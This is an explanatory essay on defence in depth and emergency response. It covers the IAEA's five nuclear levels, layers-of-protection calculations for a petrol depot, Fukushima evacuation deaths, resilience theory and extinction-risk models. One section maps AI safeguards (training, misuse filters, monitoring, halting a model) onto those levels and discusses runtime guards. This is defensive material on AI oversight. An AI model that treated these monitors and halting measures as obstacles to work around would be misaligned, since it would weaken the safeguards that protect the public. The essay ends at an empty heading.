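# Defence in Depth and Emergency Response Capacity for Catastrophic Risks

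## Layered safeguards, emergency response and how they fit together

Defence in depth protects people from a dangerous activity through several successive safeguards, so that when one fails the next still works. Each safeguard, or group of safeguards with a shared purpose, is a layer. Most layers are preventive, meaning they stop an accident or attack from starting or growing severe. When prevention fails, emergency response contains the event and protects the people in its path, and recovery repairs the damage afterwards. Both depend on response capacity, which is the people, authority, equipment, plans and practice that must be in place before an emergency.

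*Defense in Depth*, by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) historian Thomas Wellock, traces the term to the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug successive lines of trenches so that an enemy who broke through the front still faced more. The people responsible for the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, adopted the language. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators and emergency personnel, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and power, and a "last ditch" shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators. By 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was applying "defense in depth" to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

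### Five levels and one broken pipe

The standard account of the nuclear scheme is the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), better known as INSAG-10, in which an advisory group to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency set out five levels:

1. Prevention of failures and abnormal operation, by cautious design and good construction.
2. Control of abnormal operation, by instruments and automatic systems that detect faults and correct them.
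3. Control of accidents within the design basis, by safety equipment and accident procedures.
4. Management of severe accidents, by the plant's staff with whatever still works.
5. Off-site emergency response, to protect the public from a large release of radioactive material.

The design basis at Level 3 is the set of accidents that the designers explicitly planned for the plant to withstand. The first four levels exist mainly to protect a series of physical barriers around the radioactive material. In a water-cooled reactor, these are the fuel material, the metal cladding around it, the closed circuit of pipes and vessels that holds the cooling water, and the containment building that encloses them all.

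A pipe in that cooling circuit shows how the levels connect. Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so losing the cooling water is dangerous even after shutdown. The aim of Level 1 is to keep the pipe from ever breaking. Designers choose the metal carefully and make the pipe strong enough to carry more than its expected load, and maintenance crews replace parts before they wear out. Level 2 applies if a crack forms anyway. Periodic inspections should find the crack, and instruments should detect a leak and alert the control room while the operators can still return the plant to normal or shut it down in an orderly way.

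If nobody catches the crack and the pipe breaks, the plant has a loss-of-coolant accident and has already lost one of its four barriers. Designers do not expect this during any given plant's lifetime, but the design basis typically includes it, and they build for it. At Level 3, the protection system automatically shuts the reactor down and starts the emergency cooling, and the containment building holds whatever has escaped from the circuit. When this works, the core survives and people living nearby do not need to take any protective action.

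Level 4 begins if the emergency cooling fails too, including all its duplicate pumps and supplies. The plant is now in a condition its original designers did not plan for, and much depends on the operators. They try to restore the lost systems or use other equipment instead. The advisory group gives the example of using any source of fresh water when the normal means of removing heat is lost. Operators may also vent the containment through filters. They can improvise because most faults take a fairly long time to damage the core, though a large pipe break leaves less time than most.

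If the containment then releases a large amount of radioactive material, only Level 5 remains. Teams measure radiation around the plant, and authorities restrict what people eat and tell them to stay indoors or leave. The company that runs the reactor does not fully control this level. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) acknowledges that local, regional and national authorities have a large part in carrying out the off-site plans. One organisation with one budget is responsible for Levels 1 to 4, but Level 5 depends on the competence of officials who may never have visited the plant.

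### How response entered the scheme

Defence in depth now has five levels, but INSAG-10 lists three for the early years of nuclear power: conservative design, control of operation, and engineered safety features for the accidents that designers had postulated. These correspond to the present Levels 1 to 3, and all of them were inside the plant.

American regulators counted the lines of defence in much the same way. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) covers some sixty years of official documents on the subject. In one from 1967, Clifford Beck, the Atomic Energy Commission's deputy director of regulation, described three basic lines to a congressional committee: high quality in design, construction and operation; systems to keep mishaps from becoming major accidents; and systems to limit the escape of radioactive material, such as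 the containment building with its sprays and filters. Emergency personnel, such as those at Hanford, were not a separate line. Two years later, an internal study group endorsed the concept and added that the first line, building and running a plant so that it behaves predictably, should receive the most emphasis.

Research and accidents then added to the list. Studies of severe accidents found that trained staff usually had substantial time after the initial fault in which they could still save the core. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 drew attention to human error and to the long-term performance of the containment. Designers and regulators responded by adding accident management, measures against the loss of whole safety systems, and provision for emergency response on and off the site. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 drew attention to off-site planning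 and to contamination that lasts for years. By 1988 the advisory group had settled on five levels.

The American documents show that regulators were reluctant to accept emergency planning as a full part of defence in depth. In its final report of 1979, the NRC's task force on Three Mile Island described reactor siting and emergency plans as a third and "less completely defined" level of protection. It added that, apart from work on emergency plans and a proposal on siting, the recommendations made since the accident had generally aimed at the first two levels. (The Americans divided the levels differently from the IAEA group, so their third level resembles the IAEA's fifth.) In its 1986 policy on safety goals, the Commission treated emergency planning as an integral part of defence in depth. Two commissioners attached separate views to that policy, which included the complaint that the Commission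 should have decided how much emphasis to give prevention and mitigation.

The nuclear field accepts that emergency response is formally part of defence in depth. INSAG-10 states that dismissing off-site plans would be inconsistent with the concept, however good the earlier levels are. People disagree about how much weight, money and authority response should get relative to the preventive levels, and there are few rules on this. Drouin and colleagues found almost no guidance on how to judge whether a given amount of defence in depth is adequate.

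Engineers use deliberately pessimistic assumptions at Levels 1 to 3, but rely increasingly on best estimates at Levels 4 and 5. Nuclear planners have also expected the last level to shrink. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of defence in depth for next generation light water reactors* (1997), stronger early levels might reduce or even eliminate the need for most off-site planning features, though some response capability should remain as a prudent final level. Views shifted somewhat after the Fukushima Daiichi accident of 2011. An international guidance booklet that Drouin and colleagues summarise lists Level 5 countermeasures among the areas where further work would help. Including emergency response in the official scheme therefore guarantees that a plan exists, but does much less to guarantee that anyone will have the power and equipment to carry it out.

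### When layers are really separate

Everything so far assumes that the next layer still works when the last one fails. Layers are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. The threat to independence is common-cause failure, in which several layers fail from one shared cause. The IAEA glossary includes among such causes a design flaw, a manufacturing defect, a maintenance error, a natural event and a cascading failure from elsewhere in the plant.

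Some invented figures show what is at stake. Suppose each of two layers fails once in every hundred times that an accident calls on it. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or once in ten thousand. Now add a flood that accompanies one accident in a thousand and always knocks out both layers. The probability of losing both becomes

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0011,

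which is eleven times as high. Yet each layer by itself now fails about 1.1 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, a difference that tests of one layer at a time could easily miss.

Independence has a second benefit, which INSAG-10 mentions briefly. With several independent levels, no single component has to be extraordinarily reliable, so its failures are common enough for engineers to count. If a layer fails once in a hundred trials, they can estimate its failure rate from a few hundred trials. If a single layer had to do the whole job and fail only once in ten thousand trials, they would need tens of thousands of trials, and nobody has that much experience with most dangerous technologies.

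Engineers protect independence mainly by keeping duplicate equipment physically apart and by using equipment of different kinds. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a ship. Four reasonably reliable engines make total engine failure less likely than one very good engine does, and a mixture of nuclear steam and diesel engines makes it less likely still. Neither method protects against every shared cause of failure. An earthquake could break the cooling pipe, cut power to the emergency pumps and block the evacuation roads, damaging Levels 1, 3 and 5 within a minute. The IAEA group also accepted that independent levels may not be feasible for a few events, such as the sudden rupture of the reactor vessel. For these, engineers take many precautions against the event itself, through the choice of materials, inspection and extra margins of strength. The result can be very safe, but there is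 no independent level to fall back on if those precautions fail.

### The same idea in AI

Developers and researchers now apply the concept to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines defence in depth for these systems as a combination of technical, organisational and societal measures at different stages of development and use. It compares this approach to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infection although none works perfectly. The report also covers controls well outside the model, such as those on the materials an attacker would need to make a biological weapon. The table matches the main AI layers to the nuclear levels, though the fit is loose.

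| AI layer | Purpose | Nearest nuclear level |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Make the model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends | 1 |
| Pre-release testing | Find dangerous abilities and faults before users get the model | 1 |
| Misuse filters | Block dangerous requests and answers automatically | 2 |
| Monitoring | Notice misuse or misbehaviour while the model is running | 2 |
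| Halting or withdrawing a model | Stop harm that is already under way | 3 if planned and rehearsed, otherwise 4 |
| Public emergency measures | Protect people outside the company and keep essential services going | 5 |

The weakest match is at Level 3, because AI has no settled design basis. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that the NRC expects large core meltdowns to happen less than once in 10,000 years, while AI frameworks such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency, assign no specific risk tolerances. It recommends that a developer's safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe to deploy, include an emergency plan for risks that appear suddenly once the developer starts using a model internally.

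AI layers are also less neatly sequential than a reactor's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) arranges them as a chain of preventive control (evaluate, limit autonomy and access, authorise, monitor, intervene) and a second chain for severe disruption (preserve essential functions, stabilise, recover), but warns that several of these functions run at once and may share the same institutions. Recovery may even depend on the infrastructure it is supposed to replace. The paper advises investigating whether layers are independent instead of inferring it from the number of checks. This applies to the table above, whose six rows are not six independent layers.

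AI safety has adopted the vocabulary of defence in depth, along with the old question of how much to emphasise emergency response. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) takes nuclear safety as its model because that field combines emergency response with reliable operation, and it prefers several protections to a search for one technique reliable enough to make the others unnecessary. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) ranks AI safeguards by how directly they reduce risk, starting with the training data and the model and ending with society, which puts public emergency measures near the bottom.

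### Three positions

Some people think money and effort should go mainly to preventing accidents, because a system is easier to control while it is in a known state. Others think a society should assume prevention will fail, and build, fund and rehearse its response capacity accordingly. A third group thinks a dangerous activity should wait until its safeguards are understood. For AI, this could mean a release pause, which keeps new models from users while training and internal use can continue, or a training pause, which temporarily stops the training of new or more capable models.

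These views are partly compatible, and most people who think about catastrophe hold some of each. They conflict on a few questions. Do safeguards tend to fail together? If so, adding another preventive layer reduces risk less than it seems to. Does good protection lead people to neglect preparation? If so, prevention itself produces false confidence, a stronger belief in a system's safety than its safeguards warrant. Could anyone contain an AI emergency in time? If not, money for response is largely wasted, and the choice is between better prevention and waiting. If someone could, should a regulator make readiness a condition for operating? Did past pauses teach people things they could not have learnt while carrying on? And did those pauses end when an exit criterion, a condition fixed in advance, was met, or merely when people lost patience?

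## The case for putting prevention first

Supporters of prevention argue that operators know how a plant behaves in normal running because they have watched it for years, while nobody has comparable experience of the same plant with a broken pipe and half its instruments not working. INSAG-10, a report by the IAEA's advisory group, ranks prevention first on this basis. A plant's performance generally deteriorates once it leaves its normal condition, so measures that keep it there tend to be more effective and more predictable than measures that limit the consequences of leaving. Preventive measures also protect the plant's ability to produce electricity, which gives the owner a financial reason to pay for them.

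The same preference applies after an accident has begun, when the group puts restoring failed safety functions ahead of limiting a release. Two of its rules also stop the later levels from weakening the earlier ones. The first is that an owner may not use accident management to excuse a design fault, for example by installing poor emergency cooling and relying on the crew to make up for it. The second is that no one may keep running a plant with one level missing just because the others are in place. Without these rules, each new level would give owners a reason to spend less on the one before it.

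The group still wanted off-site emergency plans because it accepted that nobody can guarantee that an accident will stay within the design basis. The serious version of this view therefore puts prevention first and gives it more weight, but still requires the capacity to respond, which must never be used to justify a weaker design.

### A petrol tank, layer by layer

Chemical engineers quantify the idea using layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which began inside several companies in the 1990s and had its first textbook in 2001. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) estimate that engineers have probably carried out several million of these analyses. Bridges and Dowell, who helped invent the method, are now among its sharper critics.

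An analyst takes one accident with one cause, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies by the probability that each layer fails when the plant needs it:

accident frequency = frequency of the cause × P(layer 1 fails) × P(layer 2 fails) × …

The analyst then compares the result with a target the company has already chosen. According to Kenexis's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training*, a course for engineers, a safeguard counts as a layer only if it addresses the specific hazard, is independent of the cause and of the other layers, cuts the risk at least tenfold, and can be audited. Staff training and routine maintenance do not qualify, and the analyst may count the operator only once.

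A good example comes from British guidance that followed the Buncefield disaster of 2005, when a petrol tank overflowed, the vapour exploded and the fire engulfed 20 large tanks. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* works through a depot where Tank A receives petrol about once a week. Three things could overfill it:

1. An operator miscalculates the space left in the tank. With 52 deliveries a year, a mistake in 1 of every 100 and a 1 in 10 chance that later checks miss it, this happens 0.052 times a year.
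2. Someone opens the wrong valve and sends Tank A the petrol meant for one of its two neighbours. With 104 such deliveries, a mistake in 1 of every 1,000, a 1 in 10 chance that a colleague's check misses it and a 1 in 2 chance that Tank A is already fairly full, this happens 0.0052 times a year.
3. The level gauge fails and nobody notices, which happens 0.0006 times a year.

With nothing else in the way, the tank would overflow about once in 17 years. But the depot has two alarms. The first comes from the level gauge and, together with the operator who should respond to it, fails one time in ten. It is no use against the third cause, because a broken gauge cannot raise the alarm about itself. The second comes from a separate float switch and fails 1.7 per cent of the time, again including the operator. The frequency of an overflow is therefore

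(0.052 × 0.1 × 0.017) + (0.0052 × 0.1 × 0.017) + (0.0006 × 0.017) ≈ 0.000107 a year,

or about once in 9,300 years.

Most overflows would not kill anyone, so the calculation includes four more probabilities: that nobody notices the overflow in time to stop it (0.4), that the vapour ignites (0.3), that people are within reach of the explosion (0.05), and that it kills between two and ten of them (0.8). Multiplying everything together gives one fatal accident in about two million years, so the depot meets the target of no more than one in a million years.

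When a site misses its risk target, the usual remedy is more prevention. The Kenexis course describes a distillation column whose pressure control fails once in ten years and whose relief valve fails one time in a hundred. The column could rupture once in 1,000 years, but the target is once in 100,000 years, so a new automatic shutdown system has to reduce the risk by a factor of 100.

### Why emergency response earns little credit

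Only one figure in the depot's calculation describes anything like emergency response, and that is the 0.4 for noticing the overflow and stopping it. It cuts the risk by a factor of 2.5, while the two alarms together cut it more than 500-fold. (The depot does need that 2.5. Without it, the result would be 1.3 fatal accidents per million years, just over the target.)

Evacuation gets low credit partly because of how layer of protection analysis (LOPA) counts benefits, so the low credit is not evidence that evacuation saves few lives. *Incorporating Consequence Mitigation into LOPA* (2020) explains that the method assumes a working layer prevents the harmful consequence entirely. An alarm that gets someone to stop a pump fits that assumption, but an evacuation that rescues 90 people out of 100 does not, because ten deaths still make a multiple-fatality accident. A British working group's final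 report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, therefore advised analysts to allow for evacuation when they estimate how bad the accident would be, and not to count it as a layer protecting a whole population.

The group's other reasons mostly concern the practical difficulty of responding to a petrol overflow. Firefighters cannot stop a vapour cloud from exploding or protect people from the blast. Gas detectors have a poor record, partly because they work only if the vapour reaches them. Stopping the overflow requires a valve or pump that no earlier layer relied on, since the equipment those layers used may be what failed. In still air, the cloud can explode some time after the overflow has stopped. If the procedure is to send operators to look for the leak, it puts more people inside the cloud. Before the overflow, by contrast, the operators in the example have 40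 minutes from the second alarm to do a simple task that requires no diagnosis.

### What the Fukushima evacuation cost

Emergency response can also kill people. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the Japanese government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* reports that more than 150,000 residents had to move from that zone and from contaminated areas beyond it. Hospital patients and nursing-home residents left hurriedly by bus. Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues (2026), in *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters*, report that 43 patients from three hospitals died immediately after the evacuation and another 17 within three months. The causes of such deaths included kidney failure and hypothermia. These patients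 died because the journey interrupted the care that kept them alive, not because of radiation.

More people died later, as their injuries or illnesses worsened under the strain of the disaster and of life as evacuees. *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026), the yearly count of these deaths by Japan's Reconstruction Agency, lists 2,350 in Fukushima Prefecture up to the end of 2025, of whom 2,112 were over 65. The count excludes people whom the earthquake or tsunami killed directly. Two other prefectures on the same coast recorded far fewer, with 932 in Miyagi and 472 in Iwate.

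The earthquake and tsunami also drove people from their homes, so the nuclear evacuation did not cause all 2,350 deaths. The count is probably incomplete. According to Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026), officials consider a death only if the bereaved family applies for condolence money, which takes a lot of paperwork, and no national criteria exist for deciding cases. Still, Matsumoto and colleagues cite research in which disaster-related deaths made up a larger share of all deaths in Fukushima than in the other two prefectures, possibly because contamination kept people away from home for so long.

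Keeping everyone in place would not necessarily have been better. Some hospitals in areas where the government had told people to shelter indoors ran short of staff and supplies and had to evacuate in an emergency anyway. Nobody had planned for a release on this scale, and a rehearsed evacuation with proper medical transport would presumably have killed fewer patients. This is a reason to spend more on response capacity, but it also supports the case for prevention, because by the time officials had to choose between moving these patients and leaving them, both choices were dangerous.

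### Harm that nobody can undo

A simple formula puts the argument so far in one place:

expected loss = p × [(1 − r) × L + C]

Here p is the probability of the accident, L is the harm it would do if nobody responded, r is the share of that harm which the response averts, and C is the harm the response itself causes. Prevention lowers p, which reduces all the expected harm in proportion. Response raises r but adds C. If r is 0.9 and C is negligible, response reduces expected harm as much as a tenfold cut in p would. If r is close to zero, as it would be in a catastrophe that left nobody to carry out a recovery, response averts almost no harm and only lowering p helps.

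Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on the safety of critical computer systems, make a similar point without algebra. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they distinguish three strategies. Fault avoidance keeps errors from arising, fault tolerance catches them before they cause a failure, and resilience helps people recover from a failure. Safety engineers traditionally rely on these strategies in that order. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that resilience does not directly apply to existential or irreversible risks, although its techniques for early warning and for spotting near misses could help people impose controls in time.

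Bloomfield and Rushby give less support to prevention when they turn to AI, where they reject fault avoidance as the main strategy. In critical systems, fault avoidance typically has to keep failures below one in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot establish that rate, so engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby would instead surround the model with guards, which are simpler systems that check its behaviour while it runs, and would guard the more complicated guards with even simpler ones. A guard still prevents harm, but it belongs nearer to Level 2 of the nuclear scheme than to Level 1. Not every guard can be simple, because one that watches over a self-driving car has to recognise other cars, which also takes machine learning.

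In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (December 2024), Bloomfield and Rushby looked for this approach in company and government frameworks for AI safety. None of the frameworks they examined mentioned defence in depth or diverse safeguards. The frameworks relied on checks such as red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and on adjusting the model when they succeeded. Bloomfield and Rushby compared this to "the fox guarding the henhouse", because the model they do not trust is also the safeguard. People working on AI safety have since begun to talk about layers of protection, but the criticism still applies wherever a developer counts a model's own trained refusals as a layer of protection against that model.

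### Unlisted hazards and unmeasured failures

The most damaging objection to this approach is that it works only if engineers have listed the right accidents and know how often their safeguards fail. Buncefield shows how the first condition can fail. Before 2005, most analysts would have expected spilt petrol to collect inside the wall around the tank and, at worst, to burn there. Bridges and colleagues doubt that many would have foreseen the massive explosions, because engineers believed that petrol does not easily explode. However carefully they did the multiplication, analysts would have calculated a small risk and rejected as overkill the safeguards that the industry now considers necessary.

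Even in aviation, with its long experience and plentiful data, safety requirements can miss hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident caused by engineers failing to verify a system against its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that did not deal with some hazard. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, that hazard was a fault in a single sensor.

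The failure rates are also less reliable than they look. An example in the first LOPA textbook gave a relief valve a failure probability of 0.001. The committee behind a later guidebook looked at industry data and decided that 0.01 was more likely. Then several companies checked the isolation valves next to their relief valves. These must stay open for the relief valve to work, but workers had left about 1 to 4 per cent of them closed, with tags declaring them sealed open. The committee settled on 0.1 for a relief valve with ordinary isolation valves, until the site can prove that it does better or installs something more reliable. If the distillation column has such valves, it could rupture once in 100 years instead of once in 1,000.

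The petrol depot also misses its target under stricter assumptions. Bridges and colleagues say an analyst should never count the same work group twice in one scenario, and both of the depot's alarms depend on the control-room staff. Counting only the better alarm gives 4.7 fatal accidents per million years, nearly five times the target. Bridges and colleagues also distrust figures below 1 for the chance of a spark, of people being nearby and of someone dying, because such estimates have proved wrong in real catastrophes. Setting those three figures to 1, while still counting both alarms, gives a rate about 40 times the target. Better records would help, but the industry does not collect them. Bridges and colleagues think companies should report between 20 and 100 near misses for every actual loss, and estimate that they now report about two.

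Defenders of prevention can accept nearly all of this. The IAEA group listed factors that are hard to measure, including safety culture, software reliability, common causes of failure and some kinds of human error. It concluded that designers should limit their influence through wide safety margins, separation and varied equipment, none of which requires an exact probability. Bridges and colleagues still think LOPA has greatly benefited industry, but would reserve it for the few scenarios that confuse an experienced team. In their experience, companies overestimate risks more often than they underestimate them.

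Emergency planners can also fail to foresee accidents. A fire crew that has trained for a burning pool of petrol is as surprised by an explosion as the analyst who did not foresee it, though general-purpose equipment such as ambulances and generators helps even in accidents that nobody predicted. Engineers can also reduce the effects of their ignorance by restricting a system to conditions they understand. Reactor protection systems do this with limits on pressure, temperature and coolant flow, without tracking every detail of the core.

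This reply works well for reactors and petrol tanks but is much weaker for general-purpose AI, because developers often do not know where their customers will use a model and so cannot easily say which conditions are safe. INSAG-10 also assumes a familiar normal state to preserve, and a new frontier model has not had years of normal operation. Prevention matters more for AI than for a petrol depot because the harm could be irreversible, but that does not make it easier to achieve.

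## The case for building response capacity on the assumption that prevention will fail

Engineers can prevent only the accidents that somebody has thought of, and few would have expected the explosions at Buncefield. For this reason, people who want more response capacity expect prevention to fail eventually in a way nobody planned for, even if they agree that it usually works. They want society to decide beforehand who will act, with what equipment and on whose authority.

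### Anticipation and resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave this view its best-known form in the book *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers, usually through a central authority. Resilience means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007), a magazine article about the book, illustrates the difference with medicine. A ban on certain drugs is anticipation, while an inventive drug industry is a kind of resilience, because it might find a treatment for a disease nobody foresaw.

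Wildavsky had already drawn the contrast in a letter to *American Scientist*, dated four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began. Wildavsky (1979) argued in *Trial Without Error* that people can anticipate a danger only from experience or from theory. When experience is too dangerous to acquire, only theory is left, and the threats it can suggest are endless. Guarding against all of them costs so much that small organisations drop out, and the large ones that remain tend to respond slowly and all in the same way. Foreseen accidents then become rarer, but an unforeseen one is more likely to be catastrophic, because the money for coping with it has been spent on prevention. Wildavsky would have guarded against only the most likely or most dangerous threats and relied on variety for the rest. He had no objection to nuclear power, for example, but would have limited it if it seemed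 likely to dominate the energy industry.

When dangers are hard to predict, a general capacity to respond can reduce harm more than specialised safeguards. Suppose a town faces one of 100 equally likely and equally harmful accidents but doesn't know which. It can afford either ten safeguards, each of which completely prevents one of the accidents, or an emergency service that halves the harm from any of them. The safeguards have a one in ten chance of covering that accident, so they cut the expected harm by 10 per cent, while the emergency service cuts it by 50 per cent. But if experts could narrow the list to ten accidents, the safeguards would cover them all and would be a much better choice.

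Wildavsky similarly preferred anticipation only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it, according to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of his book *Searching for Safety*. Katzman (1988), in another review of the book, connected this to emergency planning, arguing that prevention works well for familiar technologies whose accidents are not catastrophic, but that a general capacity for emergency response may be more cost-effective for unfamiliar ones.

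Short thought Wildavsky took a good argument too far. People live longer partly because governments monitored public health before anything went wrong, which is anticipation. Trial and error can also be unfair, since the people harmed by the errors are often not the ones who gain from the trials. And some damage, such as to the biosphere, may pass a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. This last point is the most serious, because Wildavsky's method depends on someone surviving each error and learning from it. He had partly accepted it ten years before the book. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that where the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

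Later researchers have made the contrast less sharp. Woods, in *Resilience and the Ability to Anticipate*, treats looking ahead as part of resilience, since a resilient system must keep checking whether its ability to adapt will be enough for what is coming. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, compared resilience with conventional risk analysis for the threats where people tend to favour resilience, and found the two comparably suitable. Wildavsky also conceded in the 1979 letter that relying on resilience alone would overload it, so the disagreement is about how much to rely on resilience.

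### Safeguards that get in each other's way

Wildavsky and the sociologist Elizabeth Nichols thought that some extra safeguards make a nuclear plant more dangerous, which would be a reason for even a rich industry to stop adding them. Nichols and Wildavsky (1987), in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, describe the snubbers that anchor a reactor's pipes so that an earthquake will not shake them apart. An NRC inspector complained to them that four snubbers had become 4,000 or 5,000. Snubbers can fail, and they block access for inspections. They also hold the pipes so rigidly that the metal is under more stress in everyday operation, because every start-up and shutdown changes the temperature of the pipes by hundreds of degrees. Start-ups and shutdowns happen far more often than earthquakes.

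At Three Mile Island, the security checks that kept intruders out also delayed experts the plant needed during the accident. At Chernobyl, the operators were running a safety test to see whether the turbine could supply emergency electricity as it slowed down. To run the test, they disabled several automatic shutdown and cooling systems, which left them few ways to control the reactor when the accident began.

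Nichols and Wildavsky chose these cases to support their argument, so the cases do not establish that safeguards do more harm than good on average. Regulators can also recognize that a safeguard might do harm. When a Florida power company offered to start its emergency diesel generators as a check whenever the grid was under strain, the NRC's staff decided against requiring it because running the engines without a load might damage them. But Nichols and Wildavsky report that the NRC rarely decided against a safeguard for this kind of reason.

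### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents whatever safeguards their owners add. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can interact in ways that nobody designed and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly follows another, with little slack and few chances to stop and think. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, though they may be very rare.

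Three Mile Island was his main example. Workers were clearing a blocked water filter when a little water got into an air line that controlled other equipment, and the pumps supplying the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after a test, and a tag covered one of the lights that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened, as it should have, but stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had been signalled to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Their instruments also suggested that the reactor had too much water when it was losing water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was small, and the plant had some defence against most of them, but nobody had prepared for all of them to happen within a few minutes.

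Both properties have to be present. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its engineers can predict how it would fail. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to sort out problems. Perrow thought no form of management could suit a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity requires people on the spot to be free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to carry out central instructions immediately. Adding a safeguard does not help much, because it is one more part that can interact with the others.

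Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that had far fewer accidents than expected. The researchers spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a nuclear power plant. These high-reliability organisations, as the group called them, train constantly, duplicate important jobs and treat small errors as warnings. They also seemed to avoid Perrow's dilemma by changing their structure to suit the situation. On a carrier, orders normally come down through the ranks, but during flight operations even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

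*On the Edge*, a study of two nuclear plants with contrasting reputations for safety, offers further support. It describes how changes in a plant's resources can start a drift towards danger, and how poor feedback and imperfect vigilance then influence that drift. An organisation in trouble can stabilise and become safer again, so the drift need not end in catastrophe. However, two plants are a small sample, and a plant that recovered from a drift may not have faced the sort of accident Perrow had in mind.

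Accident records cannot easily settle the argument. Perrow expected normal accidents to be rare, so decades without one do not refute him, and when a supposedly reliable organisation has an accident, its defenders can say that its standards had slipped. Both views, however, support building response capacity. Perrow's implies that accidents will happen and someone will have to deal with them, while the Berkeley group's is that accidents stay small largely because of spare staff, practice and the authority to act on the spot, all of which are part of response capacity. Perrow himself thought society should give up nuclear power altogether rather than invest in more response capacity.

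Response capacity also does not appear by itself when people need it. The levees, pumps and canals meant to keep New Orleans dry failed when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010) point out that neither the government nor the residents could cope, even though the disaster had been predicted, and that a surprise could only be worse.

### Extinction as the product of three chances

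Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, then all at Oxford, took the argument to its extreme case. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), they divide the path to extinction into three steps and multiply the chances:

p = c × g × e

In this model, c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone, either directly or by preventing a long-term recovery. Prevention lowers c, response lowers g, and the third layer, resilience, lowers e. The paper uses "resilience" to mean only humanity's ability to survive and rebuild, while Wildavsky's use of the term also covers response.

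Suppose that for some danger c is 0.1, g is 0.2 and e is 0.05. The risk of extinction is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. Halving c gives 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Halving g or e instead gives the same answer, because halving any number in a product halves the product. Cutting each factor by the same absolute amount does not have equal effects. Taking 0.05 off c halves the risk, but taking 0.05 off g lowers it only to 0.00075. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve most often for their money.

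It is usually best to spend on a mixture of layers, because the cheap improvements to any one layer run out. Suppose the first halving of each factor costs £1 billion, the second £2 billion and the third £4 billion. If a government spends £7 billion on prevention alone, it gets three halvings, and the risk falls from one in 1,000 to one in 8,000. If it spreads the same money across all three factors, it can halve each of them once and two of them a second time, and these five halvings cut the risk to one in 32,000. With only £1 billion it could afford a single halving, so spreading effort makes sense only when the budget is fairly large.

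There are exceptions even then. A large asteroid impact is a global catastrophe almost immediately, so g is close to 1 and very hard to reduce. The paper recommends spending nothing on such "futile responses" and putting the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead.

The model leaves out the value of preventing disasters that humanity survives. In the example, the chance of a global catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent. Halving c or g reduces it to 1 per cent, but halving e leaves it unchanged, and only halving c makes smaller catastrophes less likely to begin. Anyone who cares about such disasters therefore has a reason to spend more on prevention, and to a lesser extent on response, than the extinction figures alone suggest.

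Improving survival is also difficult. *No Place to Hide?* reviews research on which regions could best withstand nuclear war, pandemics, huge volcanic eruptions and several other global disasters. No place is resilient against all of them. Australia does best overall, helped by its isolation and self-sufficiency, which come up repeatedly in this research. But it would still need to keep trading and cooperating with other countries.

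Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions between the layers. Travel restrictions in a pandemic might slow the spread of a disease while also delaying research on its treatment. One event can also weaken the defences against another. In 1977, two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife in the deadliest accident in aviation history. An attack on another airport had diverted so many aircraft to Tenerife that they could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

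### A registry of plans for AI emergencies

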